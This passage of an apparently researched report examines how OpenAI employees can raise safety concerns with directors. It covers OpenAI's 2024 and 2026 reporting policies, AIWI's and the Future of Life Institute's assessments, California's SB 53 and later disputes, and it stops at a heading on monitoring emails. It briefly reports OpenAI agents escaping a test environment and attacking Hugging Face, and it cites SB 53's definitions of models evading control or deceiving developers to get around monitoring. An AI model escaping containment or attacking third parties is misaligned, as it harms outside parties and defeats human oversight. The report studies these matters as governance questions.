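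The last part is too strong as a description of the board's formal powers, since the other directors could outvote Altman. Two of them, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, had recently written in the Economist that they found him "highly forthcoming". But an employee who was afraid of the chief executive had little reason to feel safe reporting to a committee he sat on, even if the other directors thought highly of him.

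The question-and-answer sessions may have been a better way to reach the directors than the hotline or the SSC, because staff could describe a concern to them directly, without a manager summarising it. But the sessions would have been a bad place to mention a test that only five people knew about.

In June 2024, therefore, neither the hotline nor the SSC met the letter's demand. OpenAI could have brought the hotline closer to it by sending safety reports directly to directors other than Altman, letting former staff use the hotline, and having outsiders check that it was anonymous.

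### Why a better channel might still not be enough

The signatories said they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient" to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. OpenAI, where a non-profit board controlled a business, was an obvious example. AIWI reports that Wainwright, who left OpenAI in June 2024, said his faith in the non-profit structure had "significantly waned" and doubted the board could control the subsidiary. Kokotajlo wanted a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" to replace private companies racing each other in secret.

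People with such doubts still had reason to ask for a route to the board. Some directors will act on a well-documented warning, and those who ignore one can't later claim that nobody told them.

On 17 September 2024, the day after OpenAI took Altman off the SSC, Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee and attached the letter to his written statement. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, was also a witness (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders told the senators that if they wanted insiders to speak about problems, they had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection. He also asked for outside testing of AI systems before and after release, and for an independent oversight organisation. The letter had asked companies to protect insiders voluntarily, but Saunders was now asking Congress for legal protection and regulation because he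 doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time.

Hilton and Kokotajlo kept trying to influence both the directors and the authorities. In April 2025 they signed another open letter by name, this time about OpenAI's plan to restructure. Fortune reported that the letter's organisers sent a copy to the non-profit's board.

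## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 2024 and its 2026 revision

In October 2024, four months after the Right to Warn letter, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which set out how staff could report problems. AIWI credits OpenAI with being the first frontier AI company (a developer of the most advanced models) to publish such a policy. The three-page document dealt mostly with misconduct. On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a 13-page version that has a separate process for safety concerns and names the SSC as a body that might receive them.

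Under both versions, company staff decide whether a director hears about a report. The revision makes it easier to raise a safety concern when nobody has broken a rule, but it drops a protection for anonymous reporters and may make a formal investigation less likely when OpenAI breaches its own safety framework. OpenAI's website still linked to the January version in July 2026, and the company doesn't seem to have published a newer one.

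### The Integrity Line

The Integrity Line is six months older than the policy. Staff can report in writing or by voice. Compliance and anonymous reporters can message each other, which is useful because a first message is often too vague. If someone writes only that "the tests for the last launch were incomplete", Compliance can't do much without asking which tests they mean.

An outside company probably runs the reporting software. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI full marks for having a channel operated by an outsourced provider (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*, 2025). But OpenAI's own staff read the reports and decide what to do with them.

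OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many reports the line has received or what happened to them, although Senator Warren's office asked for such figures in August 2024. No major AI company publishes them, according to *AI Companies*, a page for AIWI's campaign to make whistleblowing policies public. Companies in other industries often do. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

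A low number of reports could mean either that OpenAI has few problems or that few people trust the line. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of several AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey said it "feels uncomfortable" to ask about the procedures. AIWI doesn't break these answers down by company, so they may not describe OpenAI.

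### The October 2024 policy

OpenAI told staff in 2024 that they had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct. It said they could go to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The next step depended on which of two kinds of concern the person had raised.

Company staff would investigate alleged misconduct. OpenAI also had a process for sending "certain categories of concerns directly to the Audit Committee", but it did not publish the categories.

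Concerns about business or policy choices went to the teams responsible for the subject. OpenAI's examples included its strategic priorities, research and product launches. So if an employee thought a launch was reckless but couldn't point to a broken rule, the concern went to the people running the launch or their managers.

The 2024 policy did not make clear whether a breach of OpenAI's own safety rules would lead to an investigation. Its examples of reportable concerns included violations of "company policies related to the safe development, testing, or use of AI", but its passage on investigations covered only violations of law, regulation or the Employee Handbook. OpenAI did not say whether the handbook required staff to follow the Preparedness Framework, which is not itself a law. AIWI listed this ambiguity among its seven main criticisms of the policy, saying that staff could not tell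 what would trigger an independent investigation.

Employees who reported concerns also had no right to an answer. Those who gave their names "may be provided with feedback", case by case, and OpenAI promised none to those who reported anonymously. It asked staff not to investigate on their own, which is sensible when an employee's inquiries might tip off a wrongdoer or spoil evidence, but this left an engineer with little to do except wait.

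Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy's lack of detail on protections. A general promise might not reassure staff who could lose large future payouts if the company dismissed them. Like AIWI, Transformer also objected to the legal team's role in handling complaints.

### The January 2026 revision

The largest change is the new category of AI Safety Concerns. OpenAI defines one as a good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak safeguards against known misuse, gaps in launch processes and new risks from a model's capabilities. Employees no longer have to identify a broken rule to raise a concern. This addresses a complaint behind the Right to Warn letter that many serious risks were still legal.

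Compliance reviews these concerns with "relevant subject matter experts" to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It may conclude that they have and leave the decision alone. Otherwise it may escalate the concern "as appropriate" to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC, which is the only one of the three made up of directors.

OpenAI adds that this process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature". Alleged misconduct still gets a formal investigation, in which an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or policy.

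The revision also clarified that staff are "always free" to report to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in 2024 had alleged that OpenAI's contracts required staff to get the company's consent before doing so. The 2024 policy said that OpenAI did not prohibit reports to the authorities, but it did not mention advance notice.

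The new wording on the Audit Committee is weaker. OpenAI had described a process for sending certain categories of concerns straight to the committee, but it now writes that staff "may also notify" the committee depending on how serious the allegations are. Employees can't tell from the policy whether OpenAI still has its old list of categories.

### How one report would travel

Suppose an engineer finds out that OpenAI has launched a model without running a cyberattack test that she believes the Preparedness Framework required. The launch manager tells her an earlier test was good enough, but she isn't convinced. She sends a report through the Integrity Line.

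Under the 2024 policy, this is what would happen:

1. Staff receive the report and decide what kind of concern it is. The policy doesn't say who makes that choice or how she can contest it.
2. If they call it misconduct, one of the investigating functions looks into it. The Audit Committee hears of it if the report falls into one of the unpublished categories.
3. If they call it a disagreement about a launch, they refer it to the team responsible for the launch. No director hears of it unless that team, or someone above it, decides to tell one.

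Her wording could affect whether her concern is investigated. If she writes "we launched without a test that our own framework requires," she is alleging a broken policy. An engineer who wanted to be tactful might instead write "we should have tested more before launching," which sounds like a business disagreement and could lose her the investigation.

The 2026 policy is clearer than the 2024 version, though not necessarily better for an employee raising a concern. It lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as its first example of an AI Safety Concern. Its examples of misconduct include violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies only if they are intentional. The 2024 examples did not require intent.

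| | If staff treat it as misconduct | If staff treat it as an AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Who examines it | An investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
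| Later news | An update within 30 days, absent extenuating circumstances | A message when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Possible result | A finding, and perhaps discipline | Compliance leaves the decision alone or escalates it |
| Board committee that might hear | Audit Committee | SSC |
| Who decides whether it hears | Staff handling the report | Compliance, working with the experts |

The engineer often can't know which column she belongs in. The manager may have skipped the test to meet a deadline, or he may have honestly believed that the framework allowed him to rely on an earlier test. She would have to know his intentions, and the usual way to establish those is an investigation. If Compliance assumes good faith at the start, it may never collect any evidence of bad faith.

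OpenAI's general definition of misconduct adds to the confusion because it covers any violation of an OpenAI policy, intentional or not. A lawyer could argue that the skipped test is misconduct under that definition. The more specific wording about AI policies suggests that it isn't, and Compliance would probably follow that wording.

In a safety review, Compliance might discover that the SAG had looked at the earlier test and agreed that it was sufficient. Compliance could then reasonably close the case, and the engineer would have learned that senior colleagues had considered her point. Few people would want directors to spend time on such a case.

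Alternatively, the manager may have decided alone. Compliance might tell the SAG, which could recommend running the test now. That could fix the immediate problem, but the directors might still not learn that a team had launched a model without a required test. If this happened at four launches in a year, the SSC would have good reason to want to know about it, even if someone had fixed each case afterwards.

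The third case is the hardest. Suppose senior leaders knew the test was missing and approved the launch to beat a competitor. They may have been the right decision makers with all the relevant information, so the answer to Compliance's main question could be yes even though OpenAI had broken its own framework. Compliance would have to bypass the executives who made the decision to reach a director. The directors might still find out, since a board committee oversees leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework, but they would be relying on what management told the committee.

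The misconduct route also has problems. The investigator discusses any finding with partners such as HR, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome. OpenAI says it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, so that manager should not be the one who skipped the test. But the Audit Committee hears about the case only if staff decide to notify it, and OpenAI has given the SSC the power to delay a model's release. The engineer would have a better chance of establishing the facts through an investigation, but a safety review is more likely to reach the directors who could act on them.

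Neither route is designed for a launch that is a few days away. If she discovered the omission on a Monday and the launch was that Friday, OpenAI could acknowledge her report by Wednesday, send its 30-day update weeks after the launch, and still meet its published targets for misconduct reports. OpenAI has no such targets for safety concerns. It promises only that Compliance will help ensure "timely consideration" and will tell her when its review has ended.

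Her best approach is probably to describe the facts, say that she doesn't know whether anyone broke the rule on purpose, and ask Compliance to treat the report as both a misconduct report and a safety concern. She could also ask Compliance to inform the SSC. The policy doesn't forbid these requests, though Compliance doesn't have to agree to them.

### Writing to a director instead

It's unclear whether the 2026 policy would protect an employee who writes directly to a director, as Aschenbrenner did in 2023. OpenAI lets staff report misconduct "in the manner most comfortable" to them and lists recipients only as examples. A letter to a director fits that wording fairly well.

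For safety concerns, OpenAI describes normal business discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line, and says it expects people to use "the channels outlined below". If an engineer wrote to a director instead, a manager could say she had ignored this instruction. She could reply that the ban on retaliation protects "anyone who raises concerns in good faith", whoever they raise them with. She would have the better argument, but OpenAI could have settled the matter by adding one sentence saying that staff may contact directors. The omission is hard to excuse, because Aschenbrenner said he received an HR warning for contacting them.

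Her protection would also depend on what she attached. The policy lists mishandling restricted data and disclosing confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Sending test records to a director is presumably not a disclosure to a third party, but sending them to an outside expert would be. An employee who raises a concern properly can therefore still be investigated for how she handled documents.

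### The missing ban on looking for anonymous reporters

The 2024 policy prohibited OpenAI personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 version omits this rule. OpenAI instead says it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". It also promises to respect requests for anonymity and to share information only with people who need it.

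Metadata means details such as the address of the sender's device or the time she connected. If OpenAI's assurance is accurate, the company can't use metadata to trace her. But the launch manager could still identify her by asking who had complained about the skipped test. The old rule forbade him to try to identify her, but under the new one she would have to rely on the general ban on retaliation, which helps her mainly after he has found out and retaliated.

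OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for dropping the sentence. A strict ban is awkward when an investigator needs to know whether the reporter is also a witness. Korean law may also require OpenAI to confirm who has reported workplace harassment, which OpenAI mentions in an appendix to the policy. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and added exceptions.

OpenAI makes a stronger confidentiality promise to employees in the EU than to its staff in San Francisco, although it could have extended the promise to both. In the EU, it will not reveal the identity of anyone who reports a concern to anyone except authorised staff without that person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The promise also covers information that could indirectly identify the person, including details in the report itself.

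### Why OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion

OpenAI encourages people to raise safety concerns first in research meetings, launch reviews and similar discussions. It argues that judging such a concern is "a high context endeavor". The people who built a model usually know which tests matter, what an odd result means and which safeguards another team is adding. A compliance officer would have to learn this from them.

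OpenAI also expects reasonable people to disagree. It asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." In October 2026, the company's research leaders said that safety debates there happen daily and are "often spirited and highly critical", Financial Express reported.

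Much of this is persuasive. A formal investigation treats a colleague as a suspect, and researchers might raise fewer doubts if each one could start an investigation. An informal review also lets Compliance bring in experts without first accusing anybody. On a question such as whether a model's chemistry answers are too detailed, chemists and safety researchers talking together will probably reach a better answer than a team of investigators would.

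The argument is weaker for the skipped test. Deciding whether the earlier test was an adequate substitute takes expertise, and there may be no clear answer. But checking documents should mostly settle whether the framework required the missing test and whether anybody ran it. OpenAI could have Compliance formally establish those facts and leave the judgement about risk to the experts. The 2026 policy doesn't separate the facts from the judgement, so a factual claim about noncompliance goes through a process designed for differences of opinion.

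Discussion also works better for some employees than for others. A respected researcher can object in a launch meeting and expect an answer, but a new engineer might not be invited. OpenAI recognises this and offers Compliance and the Integrity Line to people who "feel uncomfortable" with the normal channels. These would be stronger alternatives if OpenAI guaranteed an answer by a set date.

OpenAI's last reason for caution is secrecy. The company distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid except in legally protected disclosures. It justifies this partly by citing its technology's importance to national security. That is a good reason to keep model details from journalists, but it doesn't explain why employees shouldn't be able to contact the directors directly, since directors already receive confidential information about models.

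### What the Right to Warn signatories would have gained

Neither version of the policy fully meets the Right to Warn letter's demand for an anonymous reporting process, though both meet parts of it.

| Demand | October 2024 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity that the sender can verify | Anonymous line and a ban on seeking out the reporter; no way to check | Anonymous line and an assurance about metadata; no way to check |
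| Direct access to the board | No director listed; some categories go to the Audit Committee | No director listed; staff may inform the Audit Committee or the SSC |
| Former employees | Not included | Included only where EU law requires it |
| Independent recipient | Government agencies | Government agencies and Congress, but no expert organisation |
| Protection | Ban on retaliation for good-faith reports | Fuller definition of retaliation; protection for going public mentioned only for the EU |

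The gap in coverage for former employees would have affected most of the letter's OpenAI signatories. Former employees could perhaps still fill in the form on the Integrity Line's website, but the policy doesn't guarantee a review or protection for those outside the EU.

The signatories also wanted protection for people who go public after other processes fail. OpenAI's EU appendix comes close to this by explaining that EU law may protect a public disclosure if the employee reported internally or to an authority and got no appropriate action in the required time, or if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent. Because this protection comes from legislation rather than from OpenAI, an engineer in Dublin might have a defence for speaking to a journalist that an engineer in San Francisco would lack under the same company policy.

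Employees have to look outside the company for expert advice. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether one kind of cyber test can normally replace another, but the experts couldn't examine OpenAI's test records.

### AIWI's evaluation

AIWI reviewed the 2024 policy and, on 27 January 2026, published a preliminary assessment of the revised one. AIWI had made 13 recommendations, 5 of which it considered critical, and found that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the critical ones. It called the revised policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company.

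AIWI reviewed the 2024 policy by comparing it with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and with the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. It also used the Future of Life Institute's data to check OpenAI's written rules against its reported practices. The outside reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer. Two others came from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German organisation that hosts AIWI, so not all of the reviewers were independent of AIWI.

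AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. According to AIWI, OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so it's hard to know how much AIWI's criticism influenced the final text. The three critical improvements AIWI identified were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the deadlines for replies.

AIWI was too generous about the deadlines. It praised the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update without noting that OpenAI makes these commitments only in its section on misconduct. The follow-up that OpenAI may offer 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, to check for retaliation, is also only in that section. AIWI's third critical improvement therefore mostly doesn't apply to someone who reports an AI Safety Concern.

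The count of 8 out of 13 also combines full and partial fixes. AIWI describes the changes to Compliance and to the scope of the policy as only partly addressing its concerns. It objected to several things that OpenAI had left out:

- Employees can't appeal to another body, such as the SSC, if they disagree with the outcome.
- OpenAI doesn't promise to refrain from invoking attorney-client privilege. In a lawsuit over retaliation, it might therefore withhold its internal discussions of how it handled a report.
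- OpenAI doesn't mention regular reports on the system's performance to the board, staff or public.
- The stricter rule on sharing a reporter's identity applies only in the EU.

AIWI also found gaps when it compared the policy with SB 53. AIWI advised employees with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before reporting them inside the company, because a good written policy does not make internal reporting safe. This is probably wise for the engineer with the skipped test, since a lawyer could tell her whether her report has legal protection and which documents she may keep.

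Karl Koch, one of AIWI's two leaders, became more critical later in the year. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, he and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that OpenAI had policed its safety staff but "not … its own behavior". He was criticizing OpenAI's conduct rather than the wording of its policy, and AIWI had warned in January that the two might differ.

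### What OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute

In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings, OpenAI said that staff could report concerns to a board member or board committee, although its 2024 policy named no such recipient. OpenAI repeated the answer in the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but its new policy doesn't list a board member either.

OpenAI also said in 2025 that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior managers on its own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. But when asked in the survey how the function got technical expertise, OpenAI selected only the authority to consult internal AI experts, not a budget for external ones. AIWI had wondered whether the subject experts in the 2026 policy would come from inside or outside the company, and this answer suggests they would usually come from inside.

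The 2026 survey asked whether OpenAI protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "full" protection but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. An employee who relied on the "full" answer and contacted a newspaper might not be protected.

These answers may describe real practices that OpenAI has not written into its policy. If so, OpenAI could help its staff by adding them to the policy. An engineer who wants to reach a board member will probably read the policy before reporting a concern, and is much less likely to look through a 100-page index by an outside organisation.

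The institute's scores require the same caution. It rates 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI's average rose from 4.8 in late 2025 to 5.4 in July 2026. Much of the gain came from the score for reply deadlines, which rose from 0 to 10 even though the deadlines don't cover safety concerns.

Two other scores look wrong. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, which the policy explicitly provides, and 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. Swapping them would leave the average unchanged because both scores belong to the same group of features.

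### Other AI developers

Of the seven developers rated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), only OpenAI had a full public whistleblowing policy in July 2025. Anthropic has since published one on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Information reported that OpenAI's 2026 revision followed similar steps by Anthropic and said it could put pressure on other developers. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had no full public policy, according to the institute. Meta was developing a protocol that would send AI safety reports to an internal governance group, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. The institute's average scores were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI, but Google's score is based largely on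 survey answers that outsiders can't check against a published policy. Anthropic's narrower policy may suit the engineer's case better than OpenAI's because it specifically covers breaches of the company's safety framework and includes a way to investigate them. However, Anthropic scored 0 for deadlines and for a separate channel for complaints about executives.

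## California's requirement that directors see employees' safety reports

Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, Compliance can close a safety concern without telling a director. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, does not allow this for some of the most serious concerns. It requires large AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for certain employees. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

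### Which employees and dangers count

The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to run this channel. That is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI evidently accepts that the act applies to it, because its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff they can report the company to California's Attorney General for failing to comply.

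The act's whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, a theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

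A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
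- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share value, however large, doesn't count as property damage.

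An employee can report a risk before it leads to a disaster. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the act to cover a warning in June that the environment was insecure, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it created a risk of harm on the scale described in the act, whether or not the actual attack did that much damage.

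### What employees can report, and to whom

A covered employee can make a report if she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated the act's rules on transparency and safety.

The second ground may be more useful. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. A researcher who sees OpenAI break its own safety rules can therefore often name a law the company has broken, which was much harder in 2023 or 2024.

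The act protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee can go to the Attorney General first. Employees who report only inside the company are also protected, whereas whistleblowers who do so can lose protection under Dodd-Frank. The list does not include journalists or outside experts.

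It also leaves unclear whether the act protects a report to Compliance, because a compliance officer usually has no authority over a researcher and may not be a covered employee. A court would probably still protect such a report, since the act requires courts to interpret it liberally and requires an internal channel, which someone has to run. The legislature could have avoided the doubt by adding the channel to the list of recipients.

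A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these disclosures. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts required employees to get the company's consent before reporting such a danger to federal authorities. The law now prohibits imposing that requirement on covered employees.

### How a report reaches the directors

The internal channel works as follows:

1. A covered employee submits information, anonymously if she wishes. She must believe in good faith that it indicates either a danger or a violation of the kinds above.
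2. The company updates her every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply to that person. The others must still receive the report.

The statutory duty depends on what the employee believes in good faith, whereas escalation under OpenAI's policy depends on Compliance's judgement. If Compliance thinks the employee has misunderstood a test, it can explain why in its response, but it must still share both the report and the response with the directors. The directors can then notice if four teams have complained about the same problem, even if Compliance had a plausible reason for closing each case.

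The duty has some gaps. It covers reports made through the channel, so directors may never see a concern that a researcher raises only with her manager. The act also doesn't require directors to discuss or answer a report. The exception for accused leaders means the company doesn't have to show them the report, but it doesn't clearly forbid the company from doing so. An employee who fears one executive may also worry about the other officers who will read her report.

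Quarterly sharing is too slow for most launches. If "quarter" means a calendar quarter, a company could share its reports with directors on 2 January and again on 30 June. An employee who reported a danger on 5 January would then wait almost six months for the directors to see her report. She would get monthly updates, but the company might release the model before then.

The act also leaves unclear which of OpenAI's boards must receive the reports, because it refers to the directors of the developer. If the developer is only OpenAI Group PBC, sharing reports with its board would satisfy the act, but the SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, might not see them. OpenAI could easily send the reports to both.

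### Burden of proof and remedies

If a covered employee reports a danger, loses her job and sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The report need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a more demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

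This could have mattered in a dispute like Leopold Aschenbrenner's. He said his security memo was the reason OpenAI dismissed him, rather than just warning him, over an alleged leak. If a covered employee proved the same about a protected report, OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the employee for the alleged leak alone.

His memo might not have qualified, however, because a rival state's military advantage isn't on the list of catastrophic harms. It would have had a better chance if it had explained how a thief could use the stolen model to make a biological weapon, or shown that OpenAI had broken the security commitments in a framework it had published under the act.

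An employee can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, but the order can't stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for unrelated conduct. If she wins her case, the court may make the company pay her lawyer's fees.

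A company is under less pressure to send directors the quarterly reports. The act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaches such as publishing misleading statements or failing to follow a safety framework, but that list doesn't include the whistleblower duties. An employee might be able to sue if a report didn't reach the board, but she would first have to find out, and employees don't normally see board papers.

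### Applying the act to three employees

**A concealed risk of mass casualties.** A researcher who tests whether new models can help make biological weapons finds that one gives expert-level help in making a pathogen that could kill thousands. Her manager removes the result from the safety summary, and OpenAI prepares to release the model without fixing the problem. Assessing such risks is her job, so she is almost certainly a covered employee, and the danger closely fits the definition. The altered summary would probably also violate SB 53 once OpenAI published it. She can use the internal channel, which should put her report before the directors, and contact the Attorney General the same day. SB 53 won't protect her if she gives the test results to a newspaper instead.

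**A rushed launch with moderate risks.** Another researcher with the same job thinks OpenAI should spend two more weeks testing a chatbot because it sometimes gives bad medical advice. The advice could seriously hurt people, but probably one at a time, and it isn't one of the listed kinds of harm. OpenAI has broken no commitment and made no misleading statement. SB 53 therefore neither protects her report nor requires the directors to see it. OpenAI's policy covers her report as an AI Safety Concern, but her protection then depends mainly on the company's promise.

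The answer could change if OpenAI had skipped a test that its published framework required. A company violates the act if it fails to follow its framework, and the employee doesn't have to show that the failure could have killed anyone.

The act may not cover an engineer who makes models run faster and happens to see the hidden pathogen result in a shared folder. Her job isn't to assess or manage catastrophic risk, though her manager once asked her to help with a safety test. The act doesn't specify how much of a person's work must involve such risks. Her lawyer could point to her job description and the emails about the test, but OpenAI could reply that one assignment didn't make her responsible for the risk.

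If she isn't covered, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code still protects her when she reports a violation of SB 53 to a recipient it lists, so she should report the misleading summary as well as the dangerous result. If there were a danger but no violation, she might have no protection under either law.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict which employees can use its anonymous channel for concerns under SB 53. AIWI took this to suggest that OpenAI treats all employees as covered, and praised the approach. But OpenAI could let the engineer use the channel and still argue in court that she isn't a covered employee.

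### The duties missing from OpenAI's policy

AIWI compared the January 2026 policy with SB 53 and found that the policy had the basic elements, including anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation. It did not find explicit commitments to four of the act's requirements.

| Missing commitment | Requirement in SB 53 | Nearest wording in OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates | Status of the investigation and actions taken, every month | An update within 30 days for misconduct; notice when a safety review ends |
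| Quarterly reports | Disclosures and responses go to officers and directors | Compliance may escalate to the SSC "as appropriate" |
| Notice of rights | A permanent workplace notice, or a written notice every year | A reference to the act and the Attorney General's hotline |
| Cases involving senior leaders | No duty to share the report with the accused officer or director | A check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct case |

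AIWI describes the third requirement as an annual notice that must be "displayed at all times", but the act lets a company either display a notice or send one each year. AIWI's fourth item is also broader than the act, which doesn't require a separate escalation process for accusations against leaders.

OpenAI may still perform the duties that its policy omits, as AIWI acknowledges. It could post the legal notice on an office wall or send it in an annual email, and it could have an unpublished written procedure for its quarterly reports. Dated notices, updates sent to people who made reports, and board records would be much better evidence of compliance than the policy.

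The omissions could still discourage employees from making reports, because someone who reads only the policy may conclude that Compliance can keep her report from the directors indefinitely.

### Enforcement so far

By mid-November 2026, no enforcement action, retaliation lawsuit or official report under SB 53's whistleblower provisions appeared to be public. The Attorney General's first annual summary of employees' reports isn't due until 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. The employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Employees may therefore have used the act without the public knowing.

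Outside groups have accused OpenAI of breaking other parts of SB 53. In February, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covered one such allegation, about GPT-5.3-Codex. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control. Neither allegation is an official finding.

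California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If any of those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the alleged conduct might also violate SB 53.

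OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In August, the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

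The Attorney General's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California law protects covered employees who report a qualifying danger or violation to the Attorney General.

### The federal bill and EU law

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not appear to have become law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health, education, labor and pensions committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action after that, and no later progress seems to be public. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, have urged the health committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection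 Act*.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department or a person's own boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double the back pay they were owed. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, describes the bill as covering current and former employees. It would also help people who work outside California, and its protection for reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" might suit a memo like Aschenbrenner's better than SB 53 does. But the bill's stated purpose is to stop employers from discriminating against whistleblowers, so it would probably not give directors another way to learn of a concern.

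The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. According to OpenAI's EU appendix, this protection covers reports of potential breaches of EU law. The appendix does not mention any regular report to directors.

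## The warnings and dismissals of 2026

OpenAI's revised policy and SB 53 had been in force for about nine months when two disputes became public. On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two employees had warned OpenAI executives about poor monitoring of new models, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who think OpenAI's explanation is a pretext.

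### The emails about monitoring

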